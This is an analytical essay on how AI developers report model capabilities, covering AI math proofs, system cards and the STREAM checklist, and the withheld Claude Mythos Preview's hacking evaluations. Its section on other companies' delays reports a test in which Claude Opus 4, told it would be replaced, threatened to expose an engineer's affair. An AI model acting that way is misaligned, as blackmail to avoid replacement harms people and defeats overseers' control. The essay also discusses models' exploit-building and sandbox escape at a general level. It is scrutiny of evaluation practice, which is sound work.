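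A valid proof may not be new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalised them in Lean. Liu notes that one of them, problem 397, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike in October 2025, the model had written a proof, but the problem had been within reach of talented teenagers.

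The Unique Games proof has a much stronger claim to novelty. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the night of the release in which Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof's central construction as completely new and "alien". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations "often irrelevant and confusing". Lean had verified the proof, but almost no one understood it yet. OpenAI has said it will improve the citations and explanations in future releases.

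Disputes over credit are harder to settle when they concern unpublished work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and Liu says mathematicians expect that version to be much easier. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the problem with Alpöge, had been using OpenAI's Codex tool. OpenAI said it was "impossible" for his prompts to have influenced its system, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Only OpenAI has the training data and records that could confirm this, so outsiders can't check the denial. The same is true of Meta's denial that it trained Llama 4 on test questions.

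Buckmaster credits much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He and Alpöge later posted a proof for the version without an outside force, which nobody had independently checked when Liu wrote his notes in November.

### Human help and authorship

A claim that "AI solved the problem" leaves open how much people helped. OpenAI said most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, people contributed little beyond choosing the problems. But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders have to take its word for most of the others.

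Software around the model can matter as much as expert help. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system Liu helped build that runs GPT-6 Astra as a team of agents, found one by itself in 20 hours. Liu has an interest in promoting Pharos, and this is a single selected case. But if the result holds more generally, saying that GPT-6 Astra can prove a theorem would be misleading unless OpenAI also named the software used.

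Readers can learn little about who did what from the list of authors. OpenAI credits its October manuscripts to "OpenAI" and names no people. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while the *Leiden Declaration*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for people, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The declaration's supporters have a good practical argument, because someone has to answer for errors, and Claude can't. But listing only Alpöge would understate what Claude did, and listing only Claude would hide an expert's contribution.

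A detailed statement of who did what would be more informative than either. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require mathematicians to detail how they used AI. Companies could likewise describe how people helped the AI, including who chose the problem, how many prompts people wrote and whether they suggested any steps.

### Cost and failed attempts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed. If the model had failed on nine problems for every one it solved, at the same cost per attempt, each solution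 would have cost up to $20,000 including the failed attempts.

OpenAI was more open in October, when it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which yielded 372 groups of related results. Counting each group as one solved problem gives a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used the same amount, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each group of results (3 × 4,000 / 372).

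Google DeepMind had reported a similar rate in February, when its research agent Aletheia autonomously solved four (0.6%) of the 700 Erdős problems in a study. The problems differed and each company chose its own, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of the systems.

Failed attempts don't weaken a proof the way discarded test runs can inflate a leaderboard score, but failed attempts do matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model is likely to solve her own problem. OpenAI's 9% success rate is a rough guide at best, since her problem may be harder than the ones OpenAI chose, but the August announcement included no success rate.

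## System cards: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reporting standards

Experts could check OpenAI's proofs line by line, but outsiders have no such proof when a company says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. They depend mainly on the company's system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but didn't publish a card until 22 days later.

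### From two pages to 120

The idea of a standard document for AI models comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Most of them worked at Google. They wanted every released model to come with a card of one or two pages, in nine parts:

- basic details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended uses, and uses to avoid
- factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera
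- the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them
- the test data
- the training data, as far as the developer can describe them
- the results, broken down by the factors above
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The main point of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was to break down results by group. One of its sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and a single accuracy figure would have hidden this.

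Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, intended or not, and also recommended outside audits.

Their template suited models that did one job. A general-purpose model can write code, translate and answer questions about viruses, and its score on each task depends on the prompt. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that the original format includes no instruction to link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. It also has no dedicated place for safety tests. Developers of the most capable models therefore began to publish much longer documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, according to Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves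 to know*. Anthropic later published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview too, although it withheld that model from the public.

Short cards are still the norm for models that anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two had a card, and 376 had information specifically about safety, but much of it was too vague to test. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" is true of nearly every chatbot, and a developer can't learn from it which prompts produce such content or how often. More popular models did not have better cards.

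### What Google had promised

Google had made three public promises to report on its models. In July 2023, it and other AI companies agreed at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to cover important limitations, the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and safety tests, including tests for dangerous abilities where publication was responsible. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the text and notes a similar pledge in October 2023 under a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies.

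The third promise came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to report their models' abilities and limitations publicly, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

These promises were voluntary, and the reporting pledges set no deadline. A company could release a model in March, report on it in December and say that it had kept its word. Apple's notice that Siri features would arrive "with a future software update" also set no deadline.

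### The missing card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and soon extended it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because this was an "experimental" release, meant to collect user feedback before the full launch.

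The first card, published on 16 April, had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, Google added 17 pages of specific results and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

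Google also changed what it promised to publish. In April, the introduction to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that reports on dangerous abilities would appear "at regular cadences, including one coming soon." By 9 May, Google had replaced this with a statement that it might update its cards "from time-to-time". The promised report had probably arrived by then, in the 17 added pages, but the introduction no longer included a commitment to a regular schedule.

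Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did the work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

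Google's defence that the release was "experimental" is weak. A company might reasonably run a trial with a few thousand volunteers before publishing documentation, but Google had offered this model to everyone. If the model could help a hacker, it could do so whether or not Google called the release experimental. Google also said it had finished the tests, so it could have published at least a summary in March.

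The charge that Google broke its word by publishing late is harder to prove, because the promises had no deadline. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says only that the delay violated the "spirit" of the Seoul commitments, and reserves "explicitly violated" for Google's silence about government testing. In April, Fortune had asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't answer. Its 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

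Google finally answered in August with a statement that could easily mislead. It said that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it shared the model with the institute only after the March release, but most readers of the statement would assume that the institute had tested the model before the public could use it. The statement was accurate if Google counted everything before the full launch as development. Even so, users would already have been exposed to any danger the institute found.

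### Other companies' delays

OpenAI published a safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's February 2025 release, the same delay as Google's. According to TIME, OpenAI published reports for GPT-5 and other models on the day of release. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model", since its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That fits the White House promise, which covered only models that beat the best existing ones, but a company that uses this exemption leaves customers without safety information about a new product. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after its release.

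Anthropic published far more in its Claude Opus 4 card. The card described a test in which the model was given fictional information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, which led to alarming headlines and complaints that nobody could trust it. Goldman worries that other companies will conclude it is safer to disclose less. Akerlof's used-car argument, in which dishonest sellers drive out honest ones, gives reason to share her worry. A reader who compares a frank card with a thin one may decide that the frank company has the more dangerous model.

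Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now collects the company's cards in one place, with the date of each update. A footnote there still treats experimental releases as a separate category. California and the EU have since required some reporting for the largest models, so companies can no longer rely entirely on their own definitions.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

A company can publish a detailed system card promptly and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, mainly objects that the companies report scores and then announce that the model is below the danger threshold, without explaining how the scores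 support that conclusion.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

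OpenAI may have been right to pass a model that beat the experts, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, and a novice with excellent advice can still contaminate the samples. But OpenAI didn't make that argument or say what score would have changed its mind, so readers can't tell what result would have made the model fail.

Anthropic's reports had similar gaps. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable. Sonnet could be less capable than Opus and still be dangerous. In an earlier report, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said that the models scored below the threshold on that benchmark and did not mention its earlier doubts.

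One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests of this kind don't require a model to remember things for long or learn on the job, so a high score exaggerates how useful the model would be in practice. This is a reasonable argument, but a company that relies on it should put it in the card, where biologists could dispute it.

### Why weak elicitation understates ability

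Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies' tests made their models look weaker than they were. His clearest example uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on part of it. The independent evaluator METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. METR's way of running the old model raised its score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 improvement Anthropic found in the new one.

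Such errors mostly understate what a model can do. Its capability is the highest score it can get with any elicitation method that users might find. A tester tries only a few methods, so apart from luck and leaked answers, the measured score can't exceed that maximum and may fall below it.

Under a hypothetical rule requiring safeguards for any model that scores above 0.4, Sonnet 3.6 would need them based on METR's result but not on Anthropic's, which is well below the threshold. A developer could therefore avoid expensive precautions without falsifying anything.

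The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would produce that jump, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts and count a task as passed if any of them worked, because it thought developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model would have a 65% chance of passing under that rule, compared with 10% if it had one attempt.

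In the worst case Stein-Perlman gives, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. He accepts Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's test couldn't support that conclusion.

The companies have said little in reply. Anthropic noted in its report that its RE-Bench scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, but didn't explain the difference. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there might be a good reason for the difference. METR may, for instance, have given the model more time or computing power. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples because they were bad, since companies disclose too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but a handful of chosen cases can't support his conclusion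 that reported abilities are in general "substantially" too low.

A company can avoid much of the problem by assuming its model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities. With those protections in place, underestimating the model's abilities matters less, and readers need evidence that the protections work.

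### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints like these into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. The checklist has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
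|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and type of attacker at issue; which scores would indicate or rule out danger; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; how people or AI models marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and other methods |
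| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have disproved it; expected progress; time to study the results before release; internal disagreements |

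Few tests need to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests that people grade and others only to tests that an AI model grades.

Google's biological results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Stein-Perlman describes them, would do badly on several of these. Google reported them before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows only what the standard would add.

Google disclosed that it used six multiple-choice tests, which should earn at least partial credit for question type. It gave no human scores or other point of comparison, so it would probably get no credit for the baseline. If a model scores 70% on virology questions, a reader needs to know whether a graduate student would score 40% or 95%.

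Google concluded that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages." That deserves perhaps half a point under interpretation, because Google didn't explain how the six scores led to this conclusion. Google also didn't say which scores would indicate danger or what result would have disproved its conclusion, so it would get no points for those. It mentioned that testers made open-ended attempts to get dangerous help from the model, but gave no results. STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover that kind of test.

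The o3 report would do better on the baseline, because OpenAI compared the model with experts. It would still lose points because the company did not say what score would count as dangerous.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer. A company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests. The company then can't quietly move the threshold when a new model scores 65%. The rule only works if the tester has tried hard to get a good score, so the elicitation criteria matter a great deal.

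STREAM grades how clearly a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could earn full marks for a useless test if it described the test well enough for readers to see that it was useless. STREAM says that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### What published results leave out

Missing detail is common well beyond biology. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public database covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 101,800 results from leaderboards, developers and other sources. (Despite the similar name, it is a separate project from EvalCards, which is a format for a short summary of one model's tests.)

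They looked for the minimum information someone would need to rerun a test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was two settings: the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, it also included the plan and limits of the test. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. On 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

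The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The typical benchmark's documentation included only 10.7% of the information the researchers wanted, such as what the benchmark measures and its known limits.

Few results had any independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

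These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. The database counts a setting as missing if nobody entered it, so some of the gaps may come from how the researchers collected results. The "one party" is often an outside tester rather than the developer. Some of the disagreements must also be due to chance, because the researchers applied the same threshold to every benchmark without allowing for sampling error. Even so, a buyer who sees a single score for a model should not assume a second tester would get the same one.

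Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave Meta a zero for training-data sources, grades companies on what they disclose about their models.

### Cost, secrecy and length

Detailed reporting would take Google little time, although companies can object that it slows them down when they are racing to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many needed only a few sentences. If a report covers ten tests, 20 criteria apply to each, and every answer takes ten minutes, the writing takes about 33 hours. Good testing is the expensive part, particularly recruiting experts for a human baseline, and a small developer might struggle to afford it. STREAM allows for this by letting a company explain why a human comparison isn't feasible.

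Security is a better reason to leave things out. A published list of the laboratory steps that a model explains well could help someone who wants to cause harm. Under STREAM, a company can remove such details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This seems a good compromise, though it depends on the institute having enough staff to read everything. Security gives companies little reason to withhold the names of their testers. Google told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and naming them revealed no dangerous information.

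Better reporting standards do little to reduce the bias of self-reporting. A company chooses the tests, runs them and writes the card. It could test a model only with its safeguards on, so that the model refuses dangerous questions and appears not to know the answers. STREAM requires the company to disclose this, but a company that wanted to hide it could lie. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Dhar and colleagues suggest that each report should name a team that must respond to challenges and give a timetable for its replies. This would help with mistakes, but catching a company that lies requires outsiders who can run the tests themselves.

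Longer cards can also make important information harder to find. Claude Opus 4's card had about 30 pages on the model's behaviour and values, including the blackmail test that drew heavy press coverage. But as Stein-Perlman points out in the discussion under his post, Anthropic's case for releasing its models rested on the tests of dangerous abilities, where its reasoning was hard to follow. A reader could finish all 120 pages without learning which biology score would have stopped the release of Claude Sonnet 4.

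Mitchell and colleagues' two-page limit is too short for such a model but would be enough for a summary at the front. There the company could list the few tests its decision depended on and, for each, the score that would have changed the decision and the score the model got.

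## A model withheld from the public: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before it published a system card. Anthropic, by contrast, published a system card of more than 240 pages on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. The company said the model was too good at breaking into software for general use, but few people could check this claim because they had no access to the model.

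### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

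Anthropic withheld the model because the same skill helps people fix software and attack it. It expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. It also wanted to build better safeguards before releasing a model of this kind to the public. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's testers were most worried about its ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

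Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold the model, according to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge the decision by comparing the model's scores with a published limit.

### The Firefox test

In a test on the Firefox 147 browser reported at the launch, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

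According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran five trials on each, so the success rate was 181 out of 250, or 72%. Mythos Preview did not have to find the flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version of Firefox. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer and which a real attacker would also have to get past.

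Almost every successful trial used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes show that the model was reliable, not that it could exploit 181 different flaws. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall it used four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a reader would infer from "181 against 2" alone.

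Carlini and colleagues also report that the model built a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. This exploit would be much stronger evidence of danger, but they could not publish the details.

### Thousands of flaws that outsiders could not see

When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. Publishing the unfixed ones would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that withholding them makes some of their claims "difficult to verify", and offer two partial substitutes.

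The first was a review by security contractors, whom Anthropic paid to examine 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic's estimate of thousands of serious flaws assumes that the unreviewed reports are equally accurate. But Anthropic sends the most severe reports to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

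The second substitute was a set of 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can recover the file from the string or find a different file that gives the same string. Anthropic promised to release the files after the software makers had dealt with the flaws, and no later than 135 days after reporting them. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that Anthropic had those exact files in April.

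Publishing hashes is a clever way to stop a company from announcing a discovery before making it. Until the files are public, however, readers can't tell from the hashes what the files contain, and Carlini and colleagues point out that they "could be empty". Fifteen files are also too few to support a claim about thousands of flaws.

Anthropic disclosed more about cost than OpenAI did when it announced ten mathematical solutions in August. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

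### Danger as marketing

Security professionals spent a week debating whether the model was a breakthrough or "marketing theater", according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is, and the warning may persuade people who would ignore an ordinary advertisement. Anthropic also planned to charge Glasswing members for the model once their free use ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

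Still, a claim can be profitable and true. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, so withholding the model would be an expensive way to advertise it.

A stronger objection is that the launch figures compared the model's hacking skills with those of Anthropic's own earlier models, but didn't show what a rival's model or a team of human experts would have found with the same budget. A company that spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them, even with an old model. Carlini and colleagues themselves advised defenders to start with Opus 4.6, which had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

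Few people could fill this gap, because Anthropic chose who got access. In June, more than 100 security experts told the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). But the experts were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models were.

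### Two versions with one name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, published the first detailed outside results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. AISI also put the model inside a simulated company network and told it to take over. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

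The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Two weeks later AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) wrote that it was comparable to Mythos but available to anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same point on 13 May in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026). If they were right, the public already had access to capabilities comparable to those Anthropic was withholding.

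That same day, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed Cooling Tower.

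Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the confusion. Mythos had an "early" version and a much stronger "April" version, which Glasswing members had. People who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version. Some of their comparisons also relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which would hide any gap between them.

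Meta had advertised a better version of Llama 4 than the one it released. The first public results for Mythos Preview instead understated the capabilities of the version Anthropic's partners had. Naming the exact version beside each score would have prevented both misunderstandings.

AISI's ten attempts are also a small sample. If the April version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the company-network attack and succeeded nine times between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time.

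### Exploit-building and the government's rerun

Tests that measure only exploit-building provide better evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the underlying scores came from the developers themselves, so the index isn't fully independent.

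One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws to exploit in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on how much control the model gains. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview gained complete control with 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 with two. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the ExploitBench team verified the results.

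The US government then repeated the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department's standards agency, included Mythos Preview for comparison in a study of a Chinese model. The table combines the figures from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) with the earlier ones.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Mythos lead |
|---|---|---|---|
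| ExploitBench, first results | 61.9% | 34.4% | 27 points |
| ExploitBench, rerun by CAISI | 57.2% | 40.7% | 16.5 points |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles), CAISI | 65.6% | 70.5% | −4.9 points |

Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench shrank by about 40% but remained clear. CAISI had rewritten the test software, which may explain part of the change. GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles is about 1.3 times its standard error, so the two models may be equally good at them.

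Anthropic's claim of a large advance in building exploits therefore held up, although its model was not the best at every kind of hacking. CAISI's figures are particularly useful because it was not trying to support or discredit the April announcement. It switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the scores measure what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

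### Finding flaws

The claim about finding vulnerabilities was less well supported. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, so the increase is weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it looks. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

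The most sobering example came from curl, widely used software whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That would still save a lot of human work.

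XBOW, a security company that tried Mythos Preview, judged it "not best-in-class" after accounting for price. According to The Decoder, giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. Anthropic's launch figures lacked this kind of comparison.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether other models could find the publicised flaws. They chose six that software makers had since fixed and told each model which file to examine, so it didn't have to search a whole program. Three models each got three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none.

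So the flaws were hard to find even with a large hint. This makes AISLE's result less damaging to Anthropic, because recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it. But David and Gervais did not test Mythos Preview, so they could not measure its lead over other models. They also call the Claude model they tested Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, which was then a year old.

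Three attempts is also far fewer than the thousand or so that Anthropic made on OpenBSD, and David and Gervais accept that a longer search might have given different results.

### What happened at the firms with access

Evidence from real software was available by November. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix them. They also published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws.

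Trivial reports do not seem to explain the rise. It also affected independent researchers without access to the model. Those who had worked only on these firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved on to other companies' products. The firms therefore probably found some flaws that human researchers would have found later.

Mosk found no sign that attackers benefited from the extra disclosures. Attackers exploited the same number of the firms' flaws within a month as before. The share they exploited fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but only because the firms disclosed more flaws, so the drop does not show that the disclosures helped defenders.

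The study can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effects of the money and attention that came with it. Anthropic also chose the firms, and China has different disclosure rules. Mosk checked the results against large companies elsewhere, but had to end that comparison in May because some of them may have joined the programme in June.

### Claims from inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. In the first weeks, some of them reported that the model had independently made a major research contribution. The system card concludes that these early claims "have not held up." Anthropic followed up each report and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

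This resembles OpenAI's mistake over the Erdős problems, except that Anthropic investigated before telling the public. The admission makes the card more believable, but it also suited Anthropic, which was arguing that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI development. A model that could do major research by itself might have crossed it.

The rest of that argument is hard to check, because Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience of using the model and acknowledged that it could not easily show outsiders the basis for its judgment. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power. One of 18 employees surveyed thought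 the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the launch, which provides some check on Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on how it covers unreleased models, but the public still depends on Anthropic to disclose that such a model exists.

Secrecy also makes other people's exaggerations harder to correct. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time (Finley, 2026). The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, and outsiders cannot inspect classified systems to check either account.
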